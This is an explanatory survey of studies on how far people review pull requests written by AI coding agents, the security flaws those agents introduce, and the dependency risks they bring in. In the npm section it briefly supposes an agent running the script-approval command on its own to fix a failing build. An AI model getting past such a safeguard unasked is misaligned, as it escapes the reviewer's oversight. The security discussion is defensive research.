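Much of this evidence comes from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by five coding agents: Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Researchers often use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from repositories that at least 100 GitHub users have starred (bookmarked). It covers late 2024 to the summer of 2025.

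Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, searched this selection for pull requests meant to improve security and confirmed 1,293 by hand. Maintainers merged 61.5% of those they had reached a decision on, compared with 77.3% of the agents' other pull requests. The security-related ones stayed open for a median of 3.92 hours, compared with 0.11 hours (about seven minutes) for the others, and drew an average of 2.5 comments each, compared with 1.0.

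The researchers conclude that reviewers treat agents' security work with extra caution, and their comparison with human authors supports this. For human-written pull requests in the same repositories, maintainers merged 79.2% of the security-related ones and 83.5% of the rest, a much smaller gap than for agents' pull requests.

But size explains most of the agents' gap. When the researchers sorted the agents' pull requests by description length, the difference in merge rates disappeared for short and medium ones. Among the longest, maintainers merged 53.4% of the security-related pull requests and 60.2% of the others. Three-quarters of the security-related pull requests were in this longest group, which lowered their overall rate. So reviewers seem warier of large security changes by agents, but by about 7 percentage points rather than 16.

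The seven-minute figure matters more for an example like the invoice export, because Siddiq and colleagues counted a pull request as security-related only if its main purpose was to prevent, detect or fix a security problem. They would have put a pull request called "Add invoice export" in the other group, however badly it handled access to invoices. Extra caution towards changes presented as security work doesn't protect against a vulnerability in an ordinary feature.

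The seven-minute median doesn't measure reading time, because a developer who uses Codex may read the code before opening the pull request and then merge it at once. The median also depends heavily on a few sources. Codex wrote almost two-thirds of the selection, and half of its non-security pull requests closed within about a minute, while Copilot's took a median of almost 13 hours. One repository, mochilang/mochi, accounts for 8,913 of the 33,596 pull requests. The median is therefore weak evidence about a company where a second person has to approve every change.

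In the same selection, Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found that Copilot's pull requests received the most reviews, averaging 3.6 by people and 4.0 by bots. Reviewers made 0.43 formal requests for changes per Copilot pull request. Devin's and Codex's pull requests typically got one or two quick reviews by people. Claude Code's waited longest for a first human review, a median of 12.6 hours compared with one to four hours for the other agents. Kraishan suggests that they waited longer because they were so large. The median Claude Code pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 61 to 96 for the other agents.

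These averages cover only pull requests with a review record, which ranged from 51.2% of Copilot's to 5.4% of Codex's. They therefore don't show how often people review a typical Codex pull request, since about 95% have no review record. A missing record doesn't prove that nobody read the change, because a developer can read a diff and merge it without leaving a formal review.

*More Code, Less Reuse* found that reviewers expressed more neutral or positive emotions about agents' pull requests than about people's, and less anger and disgust, even though the agents' code was more redundant. The paper calls this a blind spot and suggests that reviewers relax when code looks correct and passes its tests. That is plausible, but reviewers might also be calmer because there is little point in getting angry with a program. Tone is also weak evidence of what reviewers miss, since a polite reviewer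 can still reject the change.

### How many changes a person reads

Estimates of how often people review agents' changes vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 11,048 closed pull requests by agents in AIDev, all from repositories with at least 500 stars. Only 1,249 of them (11%) had no comment from a person. This is the most reassuring estimate, but a comment is weak evidence of review, since it could be a question about the title or an instruction to the agent to try again.

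*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) separated reviews by people from reviews by AI agents. In repositories with pull requests by both agents and people, 71% of the agents' pull requests were reviewed. Of those, 57.6% had reviews from AI agents alone, 34.3% from both agents and people, and 8.1% from people alone. People therefore reviewed about 30% of all the agents' pull requests (42.4% of 71%).

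People reviewed almost the same share of pull requests written by other people in the same repositories, 30.8%, so they were not neglecting agents' code in particular. About a quarter of their comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an agent, compared with under 2% on people's. Some of what counts as human review of an agent's work is therefore the developer telling the agent what to do next.

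Review is far more common in some other projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories from 224 organisations, mostly prominent AI developers. It counted a pull request as reviewed if someone other than the author had left a formal review. About 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use were reviewed throughout the study period, which began in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI use was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points.

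The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people, whose many AI-written changes got little review, had pulled the average down. The lowest review rates belonged to contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently because they run many agents at once. In early 2024, before such agents were in use, other people reviewed about 50% of the fleet operators' pull requests, which was already a lower rate than for other contributors. That share later fell below 30%.

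*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most of the open-source pull requests people wrote with AI help closed without an explicit review. About two-thirds of them came from people who owned none of the code they were changing. Maintainers approved work from contributors with little ownership faster and with less scrutiny than work from core members. The pattern was reversed for pull requests written without AI. Newcomers' changes probably need more checking, because newcomers are less likely to know the rules that a diff doesn't show.

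None of these studies shows that using an agent makes people stop reviewing. Projects that routinely review changes mostly review agents' changes too, while those that rarely do so merge agents' changes unread, along with everyone else's. Review declines most clearly among people who produce a lot of code with AI, which raises the question of what happens when a whole company does so.

### A company that doubled its output

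*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer asked its engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output by merged pull requests per engineer. The study uses company records from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Unlike the AIDev selection, these records include the months after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which many developers regarded as large advances in coding.

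The company roughly reached its target after ten months. Each active developer opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost none before the target to about 90%. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of people reviewing them grew to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Towards the end, the company began to let some pull requests through with AI review and automatic approval.

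Silent approvals made up a larger share of the reviews that people still did. He and colleagues distinguish reviews with a written comment from silent approvals, in which the reviewer clicks "approve" and writes nothing. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share with only a silent approval stayed at about half. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, as before, and silently approved about twice as many. A silent approval may follow a careful reading, but the records can't show whether it did.

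Percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests grew so much. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, about 11 had no human review. A later period of the same length had about 310, of which about 99 had none. By this rough calculation, nine times as many changes went without a human review. The number with a written comment also rose, from about 39 to 65, so reviewers were doing more work than before, but output had grown faster.

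The decline in review affected all of the company's code, most of which AI was now writing. Among pull requests by the same developer in the same month, after adjusting for size, those with the AI label were as likely as the rest to get a human review. They also drew about 9% more comments from people and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

The company was unusually keen on AI and didn't limit what its developers could spend on the tools, so the researchers treat their productivity estimates as an upper bound for the industry. Companies that adopt AI more slowly may be able to hire or train reviewers in time. At this company, the share of pull requests that received a silent approval stayed at about half, so an outside observer counting approvals would have seen little wrong.

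### What a flat revert rate can show

The share of the company's pull requests that were reverts, meaning changes that undo an earlier one, fell slightly. It might have risen if reviewers had been letting more bad code through. The merge rate was roughly stable, slipping from 91% to 85%. He and colleagues give the merge rate little weight because the standard for merging had changed, but they read the figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

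That reading is fair, and it counts against the fear that unread AI code would quickly break everything. A change that crashes the product tends to get reverted within hours, whoever wrote it. A large increase in such changes would probably appear in the company's records.

Quieter faults are another matter. A revert happens only if a change has a serious fault, somebody notices it, and the team decides to undo the change and not to repair it with a further one. The share of changes that a team reverts, *r*, is then roughly:

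*r* = *d* × *n* × *u*

Here *d* is the share of merged changes with a serious defect, *n* is the share of those defects that someone notices in the period studied, and *u* is the share of noticed defects that lead to a revert. Suppose that 4% of changes have a serious defect, people notice half of those defects, and half of the noticed defects lead to a revert. The team then reverts 1% of its changes. If the share of defective changes doubles to 8% and people notice only a quarter of the defects, the team still reverts 1%.

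*n* could fall when people read less code, since reading code is one way they find faults, before or after the merge. Nobody has measured *n* at this company, so a flat revert rate could mean either that the code is safe or that faults are going unnoticed. The reviews the company lost may never have caught much, or its AI reviewers may have caught the same things.

The company's bug fixes don't settle the question either. The researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, AI had raised each developer's output of bug-fix pull requests to 2.6 times the earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall. They could not tell whether developers were using AI to clear a backlog of old bugs or were repairing new ones. Developers who had merged an AI-written change were not especially likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within one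 or two weeks, but the researchers call this evidence only suggestive because they could not see whether a fix touched the same files.

Kraishan found that revert rates also differ between agents. Within 90 days of merging, teams had reverted 6.1% of Codex's pull requests, 11.5% of people's and 14.5% of Devin's, while the other three agents did not differ significantly from people. Codex may write safer code, or developers may give it simpler tasks. The method can also miss reverts. Kraishan looked at later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most, and counted those whose messages described a revert. The count therefore excludes cases where a developer rewrote the faulty code without mentioning a revert.

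The invoice export would have looked like a success in both studies. It works for every customer who asks for their own invoices, so no one complains, and the team has no reason to revert or fix it. The flaw shows only when someone tries another customer's invoice number, and if that person is a thief, the shop may not hear about it within 90 days.

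## Defects and security flaws in code written by agents

Weak review does more harm when the submitted code contains more flaws. Agents now avoid many textbook security mistakes, but they still regularly make others. Spotting these mostly takes more knowledge of the rest of the system.

### Flaws visible in one line

Some flaws take only one line of code. Command injection, for example, works like SQL injection, except that the program pastes the user's text into an operating-system command. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which six AI models each wrote the part of a server that attaches storage drives with the system's `mount` command. Four passed the folder names to the system as separate items in a list, so the system could only treat them as names. The other two pasted the names into one string for the command shell. If someone stored a folder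 name ending in `; echo hello`, these two versions would mount the drive and then run `echo hello`. All six versions passed the functional tests.

A hardcoded key is another flaw that fits on one line. If the shop's code contains the secret it uses to sign login tokens, anyone who reads the code can forge a token and log in as any customer.

The security company Theori built or rewrote 28 applications with AI models and scanned them with its own product, Xint, expecting to find many injection flaws. Xint's *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code* reports that injection barely appeared, although about a tenth of the findings it counts are in the injection category. In Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app*, Theori's chief technology officer, Andrew Wesie, explains that models understand well-documented flaws better and that these flaws take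 less context to find and fix.

Hardcoded and default secrets were more persistent. They made up 11 of the 23 critical findings in the 27 small applications the models built from scratch. Theori guesses that models copy them from quick-start examples, where a default secret lets the program run right away.

### Flaws that depend on the rest of the system

The missing ownership check in the invoice export is a different sort of flaw, because the three lines are wrong only in a service that can read everyone's invoices. Agents also write security code that never runs. Suppose the shop asks its agent to stop people from guessing passwords, and the agent adds the function in the first file below:

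```
# login_limit.py
def limit_logins(request):
    if recent_failures(request.address) >= 5:
        reject(request)

# shop.py
before_each_request(check_session)
add_page("/login", log_in)
```

The shop's program runs every function registered with `before_each_request` before it answers a request. The agent wrote `limit_logins` but never registered it, so the limit never applies and an attacker can keep guessing passwords. The missing line, `before_each_request(limit_logins)`, belongs in `shop.py`, which won't appear in the diff if the agent didn't edit it. The reviewer sees a sensible, well-named function, and a test that calls it directly will pass.

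Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes a 2026 test in which DryRun Security, which sells a code-scanning tool, had Claude Code, Codex and Gemini each build a web application for tracking children's allergies and a browser racing game. DryRun reports that every codebase defined a rate limiter but no agent connected it. In the game, all three agents also wrote a correct login check for ordinary requests but left it off the WebSocket connections, which stay open for live communication.

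DryRun's tool flagged at least one vulnerability in 26 of the 30 pull requests and counted 143 issues over 38 scans. The total may include some issues more than once, since there were more scans than pull requests. The company used its own product to detect the issues, and no human team built the same applications for comparison.

Unlimited use of resources is harder to recognise, because the right limit may not be written down anywhere. An order page that accepts any page size works well until somebody requests ten million orders at once. Theori put 93 of its 434 findings (21%) in this group, more than in any other. Wesie says that to avoid such flaws, a model would need information about how many requests the service should handle.

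A race condition is an error that appears only when two things happen at nearly the same time. Suppose a shop's code reads the balance of a £50 gift card, checks that it covers the order, and then subtracts the price. Two orders sent together can both read the full balance before either subtracts from it, so the customer spends the card twice. Every line looks right, and a test that places one order at a time passes. Theori counted 30 findings of this kind.

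Theori also found that problems with permissions made up 11% of findings in the small applications but 28% in the one large one, an established PHP product that AI had rewritten to make it more secure. Theori attributes the difference to how easy it is to forget an ownership check somewhere among hundreds of endpoints. That is plausible, but with only one large application, the effect of size can't be separated from the effects of its other differences. Xint's report also describes all 434 findings as proven exploitable in one place and as "not exploit-proven" in another.

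A small test by Ong and Vikati (2026), who don't sell a scanner, gives some support to both firms. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, they had each agent build the same web application six times, three times with each of two frameworks (ready-made foundations for web programs). They then ran 33 scripted attacks and checks against each version. The instructions didn't mention slowing down repeated login attempts, and none of the 12 versions did so. Only three rejected very weak passwords. All 12 blocked path traversal, in which an attacker tricks a server into handing over files outside the intended folder.

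The choice of framework affected the results more than the choice of agent. The agents met 92% to 96% of the stated requirements with FastAPI but averaged 73% to 75% with Next.js. About half of that gap came from protections that FastAPI supplies automatically, so some of an agent's apparent skill at security may be due to the framework.

### Benchmarks that test function and security together

The invoice export would get full marks on a benchmark that only checks whether code works. Several newer benchmarks also attack the finished program. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) describes two of them. BaxBench has 392 tasks in which a model builds the server side of an application, and a solution counts as correct and secure only if it passes the functional tests and no exploit succeeds. DualGauge applies the same two requirements to 307 shorter tasks, with a language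 model judging the test results. Endor Labs, which sells security tools, reports in *Is AI Coding Safe?* that it ran agents on SusVibes, a benchmark developed at Carnegie Mellon University, and found vulnerabilities in about 83% of the code.

Wu and colleagues built a broader benchmark from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. They removed the code around each vulnerability and asked models to write a replacement from a description of what the code should do. The descriptions never mention security. Each vulnerability yields three tasks: replacing a function, replacing a whole file, and rebuilding a larger part of the repository. The models could build and run their code but could not see the tests or use the internet, and they had one attempt at each of the 450 tasks.

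| Model | Code works | Code works and is secure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% |

The share of attempts that both worked and were secure varied widely by type of flaw. Pooled over the six models, it was 34.3% for memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list, and 0.7% for disclosure of private information. The flaw closest to the invoice export lets a user reach other people's records by supplying a different identifier. On tasks testing for that flaw, 98.4% of attempts worked and 19.8% were also secure.

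Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to where each defence comes from. Checking that a list isn't empty is part of writing a good loop, whether or not anyone is thinking about attackers. But which records a customer may see is a matter of policy, which a model can't work out from the function it is writing.

One example of a missing policy comes from LocalAI, a program that runs AI models on a user's own server and installs new models from an address. An address beginning with `file://` refers to a file on the server itself. All six models wrote code that would read any such file, including the system's list of user accounts. The real fix was a single check that the file is inside the folder for models, but the task description didn't ask for it.

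The agents' own tests did not always catch security flaws. In another task, Kimi K3 rebuilt a feature that imports settings from an uploaded archive. It wrote and passed its own 33 checks, and fixed the handling of corrupt archives along the way. None of the checks used a malicious archive, and the finished code would let an attacker create objects and write files on the server by uploading one.

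Wu and colleagues also repeated the test on four of the models with one added sentence asking for secure code. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 gained about 16 points each, with little change in how often their code worked. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one point. The added sentence hardly helped with private information or with addresses that a server should refuse to fetch. Braz and colleagues saw a similar effect of prompting in human reviewers, who found many more flaws when asked to look for them.

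Stating the actual rule probably works better for such flaws. Ong and Vikati's instructions included "Users should only see their own jobs", and both agents passed every access test with FastAPI. The shop could likewise tell its agent that customers may export only their own invoices. Somebody still has to think of the rule, and anyone who does might also notice in review that it is missing.

The benchmark does not show that three-quarters of agents' everyday code is vulnerable, because every task comes from a place where the original developers had made a security mistake. When choosing among public vulnerabilities, the researchers also favoured those with large fixes in large codebases. No people attempted the tasks for comparison, and the original developers would by construction have scored zero. Several models reproduced the original code from memory, including the flaw, which is less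 likely to happen with a new feature in private code. However, each task tests for only one known vulnerability, so a solution that passes could contain others. Members of Alibaba's Qwen team co-wrote the paper, and a Qwen model helped write the tests and descriptions, but Qwen3.8-Max came third.

The results also qualify Theori's encouraging findings about injection. On tasks derived from real command-injection flaws, about a third of attempts produced code that was both working and secure, and for SQL injection the figure was 19.4%. Agents may avoid injection flaws in the simple cases that make up most of a small new application but still introduce them in the difficult cases that experienced developers got wrong.

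### Agents compared with people

Researchers have to look at real projects to find out whether agents write more flaws than people do. Kraishan's study, cited earlier for its revert rates, also searched the added lines of 8,933 pull requests in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript for text patterns that suggest eight kinds of vulnerability. Researchers call such a pattern a security smell because it may turn out to be harmless.

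Kraishan found at least one smell in 2.9% of agents' pull requests, compared with 4.6% of people's. Hardcoded credentials appeared in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's. Code that runs text as a program, which can let attackers run their own commands, appeared in 0.2% of agents' and 0.8% of people's. No kind of smell was significantly more common in the agents' code. The share of pull requests with at least one smell ranged from 1.6% for Cursor to 9.5% for Claude Code, though Claude Code's pull requests were also far larger.

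These are mostly flaws visible in one line, because those are all a text search can find. It would not flag the invoice export or the unconnected login limit, and Kraishan acknowledges that the method misses flaws that depend on context. It can also overcount. An early version of the path-traversal pattern matched ordinary import lines and inflated that count about 150-fold before Kraishan corrected it. The code is also older than the models in the benchmark.

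Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026), in *Trust but Verify?*, searched with language models instead. They examined 16,112 file changes from 4,022 agent pull requests and found at least one smell in 38.9% of the pull requests. This is much higher than Kraishan's 2.9%, but they looked only at high-risk files, such as pipeline settings, shell scripts and files that hold secrets. They also counted a wider range of problems, and 82.3% of the smells concerned how a project fetches outside code, such as installing a package without specifying an exact version.

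Sakib and colleagues combined the findings of two models and checked them against human labels for 376 changes. Agreement was good, with 90.8% of the smells the models flagged matching the human labels, but the models missed 22.5% of the smells that people labelled. Even a correctly identified smell may not be dangerous. Of 272 correctly labelled secrets, only 74 were genuine credentials.

People had introduced 67.6% of those 74 genuine credentials, even though agents had opened the pull requests. This fits Kraishan's finding that agents are less likely to hardcode credentials. Theori's critical findings are compatible with this because they came from new applications, where the model had to set up the secrets itself. In an established project, somebody has usually done that already.

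Sakib and colleagues report that human and automated review missed 81.1% of the genuine credentials before integration. That figure corresponds to the 60 credentials that nobody commented on or reported. Their chart labels these "silently removed", so people may have noticed some of them and deleted them without comment.

By contrast, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that commits written almost entirely by agents introduced more problems flagged by a scanner than commits written by people. The study collected almost 18,000 agent sessions from developers who had agreed to share their logs, which record who wrote each line. It ran Semgrep, a static scanner, on the code before and after each commit to count new findings. Commits written entirely by people added 0.12 findings per 1,000 lines, those written jointly added 0.15, and those in which an agent wrote at least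 99% of the code added 0.47, nearly four times the human rate.

The comparison may be misleading. The rate for all commits was 0.13, almost the same as for human-only commits. If that figure pools all lines, agent-written commits would have supplied only a few per cent of them, although they came from 41% of sessions. The human-only commits must then have been much larger on average. Some may have contained generated files or code copied in bulk, which would lower their rate per line without showing that people write safer code. Scanner findings can also be false alarms, and developers who volunteer their logs may not be typical.

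The two studies also measured different things, so agents could do better in one comparison and worse in the other without either study being wrong. Kraishan counted flawed pull requests to popular repositories in the first half of 2025 and could not tell whether the human authors had used AI. Baumann and colleagues counted findings per line in commits from 2026 and knew the author of each line.

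### Maintenance after the merge

Flawed or badly organised code should need more repairs after it is merged. To measure this, Kraishan divided the number of later commits, the same ones used for the revert rates, by the number of lines in the original change. The median was 5.3 later commits per 100 changed lines for people and 0.5 for Claude Code. Copilot and Cursor were also below the human level, and Codex and Devin were about equal to it.

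Claude Code's figure depends heavily on the size of its pull requests. The calculation divides commits to one file by the lines changed in all files, so a large change almost automatically gets a low score. Claude Code's median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people. As a rough check, multiplying the median score by the median number of lines changed gives about 2.5 later commits for a typical Claude Code pull request and 2.8 for a person's. Kraishan also found only a negligible difference when comparing the raw counts.

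The results still count against the prediction that agents' code would need constant repair, since none of the five agents' code received significantly more later commits per line than people's code. As with the revert rates, this may be partly because the agents had easier tasks. Later commits can also add features as well as fix mistakes, and a file may go unchanged for 90 days either because it is sound or because nobody has looked at it.

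### Flaws per change, per line and in production

A comparison between agents and people can depend on what is counted. Claude Code's pull requests were twice as likely as people's to contain one of Kraishan's smells, but the difference in smells per line was negligible. Reviewers need the rate per pull request to decide how carefully to read the next one, while managers comparing two ways of producing the same amount of code need the rate per line or, better, per finished feature.

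None of these studies counted how many flaws reach production and stay there, which is what matters to the shop's customers. Wu and colleagues tested code before anyone could reject it. Kraishan's search included pull requests that were never merged. Baumann and colleagues counted only committed code, and only 59.4% of the code agents wrote ended up in a commit. People deleted most of the rest. In DryRun's test, the tool flagged 87% of the pull requests, yet Codex's version of the allergy application finished with eight issues, one fewer than the starting code.

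The number of flawed changes that reach production is roughly:

*F* = *N* × *p* × *m*

Here *N* is the number of changes proposed, *p* is the share that contain a flaw, and *m* is the share of flawed changes that get past every check. A company that replaces human authors with agents might lower *p* but raise *N*. Suppose *p* falls from 4.6%, Kraishan's rate for people, to 2.9%, the rate for agents, while the number of pull requests grows to 3.1 times what it was, as it did at the company that He and colleagues studied. For every 100 pull requests it had before, 4.6 of them flawed, the company would now have 310, about 9 of them flawed.

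So the average change is safer, but the company produces almost twice as many flawed changes. To keep *F* from rising, its checks would have to roughly halve the share of flawed changes they let through. At the company He and colleagues studied, human review became less common over the same period, so any improvement in *m* would have had to come from automated checks or better review of the changes people still read.

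## How a dependency change brings in code that nobody reviewed

A reviewer can read the code that an agent wrote, but a pull request can also bring in code that doesn't appear in the diff. If the shop's agent adds a spreadsheet library, the diff shows only the line that names it, while the build fetches the library and every package it depends on.

### From one line to running code

Suppose the shop's program runs on JavaScript and uses npm, the language's main package manager. The agent adds this line to `package.json`, the project's manifest, which lists the packages that the project uses directly:

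```
"example-sheets": "^2.4.0"
```

The caret lets npm install any version from 2.4.0 up to, but not including, 3.0.0. The reviewer sees the package's name and this range, and can look up both.

Next, npm's resolver picks a version within the range, normally the newest. It reads that version's manifest and repeats the process for each package listed there. If the library brings in 20 packages of 500 lines each, the agent's one-line change adds 10,000 lines to the product that don't appear in the diff.

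*How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) counted indirect packages, the ones brought in by a project's declared packages, in 50 popular projects from each of ten registries. The npm projects declared 30.9 packages on average and pulled in another 52.8. Java projects using the Maven registry declared 5.4 on average and pulled in another 74.9. In one Java example, eight declared packages became 127. The npm counts include tools used only to build the software, so not all of these packages reach production.

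The resolver records its choices in a lockfile, which gives the exact version of every package and usually a checksum, a short code that changes if the package's contents change. The reviewer may see hundreds of new lines in the lockfile, which show what packages are being added but not what they do. According to Arafat, Maven, Python's registry PyPI and .NET's NuGet have no lockfile by default. Without one, a version range can lead to a different version each time someone builds the product, so production may run a version that didn't exist when the reviewer approved the change.

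Some packages include install scripts, commands that the package manager runs right after fetching the package. They have legitimate uses, such as compiling part of the package for the local machine. npm used to run them automatically, so a new package could execute commands on the agent's machine before anyone had opened the pull request, and again in the pipeline. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced that npm 12, released in July, runs these scripts only if the project allows them.

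According to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), developers approve a script by running a command that writes the approval to `package.json`, so the approval appears in the diff. An agent could run that command itself to fix a failing build, and the new line might be the reviewer's only sign that it did.

Finally, like all merged code, the library runs with the permissions of the shop's service. It needs only the rows of one export, but it can read every invoice that the service can unless the team isolates it at run time. The effects *E*(*c*, *S*) of a change include those of every package it brings in.

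### How often agents change dependencies

*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) covers 26,760 agent pull requests in four programming languages from the AIDev dataset. Agents imported a library in 29.5% of them, but only 345 (1.3%) added a new dependency to a manifest. Most of the commonly added packages were testing and development tools. The agents specified a version for 75% of the new dependencies, which Twist and Zhang call good practice. Specifying a version makes builds more predictable, but that version may be old or vulnerable.

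*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) reports 117,062 dependency changes in the same dataset, 53,277 of them by agents and the rest by people. These counts are groundwork for DepDec-Bench, a proposed test of how well agents choose dependencies.

The two studies seem to disagree about how often agents change dependencies, mainly because they count different things. Twist and Zhang report the share of pull requests that add at least one new dependency. Singla and colleagues count every addition, removal and version update separately. If an agent starts a new project with 40 packages, Twist and Zhang count one pull request, while Singla and colleagues count 40 changes. If an agent updates ten existing packages, Twist and Zhang count nothing, while Singla and colleagues count ten changes.

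This doesn't explain the whole difference. Singla and colleagues counted roughly 24,000 additions, about 45% of the agents' changes, while Twist and Zhang found only 2,128 new dependencies. Some of the gap arises because Singla and colleagues covered seven package registries and Twist and Zhang covered only four languages. Twist and Zhang may also have missed some additions. They found new dependencies in only 9 of 7,480 JavaScript and TypeScript pull requests, which seems low for languages whose developers use so many small packages. The true share of pull requests that add a dependency could therefore exceed 1.3%.

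### Versions with known vulnerabilities

Singla and colleagues checked each added or updated dependency version against a public database, counting only vulnerabilities disclosed before the pull request opened. Agents chose a vulnerable version in 924 of 37,574 cases (2.46%) and people in 659 of 40,110 (1.64%). In each case, a reviewer would have seen only an ordinary version number in the diff. A patched version was already available for 86.58% of the agents' vulnerable choices and 83.31% of people's.

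The agents' choices were also harder to repair, because 36.8% of them needed a new major version to reach a safe release, compared with 12.9% of people's. A new major version may break existing code. Agents' pull requests fixed 826 vulnerabilities and introduced 924, a net increase of 98, while people's fixed 1,975 and introduced 659, a net decrease of 1,316.

These rates are per dependency, but people made more vulnerable choices than agents per pull request. People changed almost ten dependencies per pull request, while agents changed fewer than two. That works out to about ten vulnerable choices per 100 pull requests by people and fewer than three per 100 by agents, though a few very large pull requests may account for many of them. Singla and colleagues also acknowledge that people and agents may have had different tasks. For example, if maintainers kept security upgrades for themselves,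 people would fix more vulnerabilities regardless of the agents' abilities. A vulnerability in a package also does harm only if the project uses the affected part in a way that an attacker can reach.

### Stale versions

An agent may write a version number from its training data, which can be a year or more out of date. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) calls a dependency stale if its manifest entry does not resolve to the latest release. When the latest release of the Python package `requests` is 2.34.2, `requests==2.31.0` is stale, but `requests>=2.31.0` is not, because it allows 2.34.2.

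Researchers gave coding agents 60 tasks, ten for each of six kinds of manifest. Each task asked for a feature without mentioning dependencies. They ran every task three times with each of two agents, Claude Code (using Claude Opus 5.5) and OpenCode (using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). Among runs in which the agent declared the expected package, Opus declared a stale version in 42 of 146 (29%) and DeepSeek in 54 of 139 (39%).

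Most of the stale runs came from tasks about GitHub Actions, where a workflow file names reusable pipeline steps. All 30 runs by each agent on those tasks were stale, because the agents wrote tags from memory, such as `actions/checkout@v4` when the current release was v7.0.1. In the other tasks, 10% of Opus's runs and 22% of DeepSeek's were stale. Neither agent declared a stale npm or PyPI package, mainly because they used commands that look up the newest version. So the shop's agent would probably have chosen a current spreadsheet library.

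The paper's tool, YUL, is a hook, a program that the agent's software runs automatically at a fixed point in its work. When the agent tries to save a manifest, or to run an install command that specifies a version, YUL looks up each package in its registry. It blocks the action if the agent has pinned an old version, written a range that excludes the newest one, or named a package that doesn't exist. It then sends back a message with the version to use, and the agent tries again. This is more reliable than an instruction in the prompt, which the model may not follow.

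With YUL installed, Opus ended on the latest release in 39 of 42 stale runs (93%) and DeepSeek in 52 of 54 (96%). In two of its three failures, Opus declared the package in a part of the manifest that YUL doesn't read, and in the third it kept an older version for compatibility. In DeepSeek's two failures, YUL suggested versions newer than DeepSeek's training data, and DeepSeek concluded that they were fake and that someone was attempting a prompt injection. YUL removed most of the stale dependencies, but these failures contradict Sharma and colleagues' description of it as a guarantee against them.

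An outdated version is not necessarily dangerous. The agents chose some old versions deliberately, such as an older release of the Kotlin language for a project that had to run on Java 7. The paper cites a finding by Cox and colleagues that systems with outdated dependencies are four times as likely to have security issues. Part of that difference may arise because teams that neglect updates also neglect other things.

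### Invented package names

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can collect these names by prompting a model, register one of them, and upload malicious code under that name. The next developer who follows the model's recommendation then installs that code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. Anyone with an email address can register a package on npm or PyPI, and neither registry reviews first uploads.

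The most recent measurement of how often models invent package names is in Churilov's *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026). He put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models in April 2026 and checked the packages they named against the live registries in November. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions referred to invented packages. In a 2024 study that used the same questions, commercial models averaged 5.2% and open-source models averaged 21.7%. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave higher rates for 2026, partly because they counted packages as invented when correct code used an import name that differs from the registered name.

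All five models invented 104 of the same package names, so an attacker who registered one could reach users of several companies' models. Attackers do not seem to have exploited this much. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 (1.1%) were registered within about six months. One of those packages carried malware, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others. A list of the shared names was accidentally public for that whole period. People registered names from the list no more often than the rest, but the comparison was too small to detect anything but a large effect. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

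These rates probably overstate how often a coding agent's pull request would contain an invented name. The models in the study answered each question once, without tools. An agent that tries to install a nonexistent package gets an error and can correct the name. If it doesn't, the build fails in the pipeline. Neither safeguard works once an attacker has registered the name, because the package then installs normally. YUL's check for nonexistent packages has the same gap. A reviewer sees a plausible name in the manifest and would have to look up who published the package, when, and how many people use it to spot the problem.

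### Real packages that turn malicious

Even a well-known package from a trusted publisher can contain malicious code. In November 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's official toolkit for building AI agents, on PyPI. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026), these versions stole passwords and access tokens from the machines that installed them. The malicious code was in a file that Python runs every time it starts, so it could run without an install script, even if no program used the framework. The framework still worked, so a project's tests would probably have passed.

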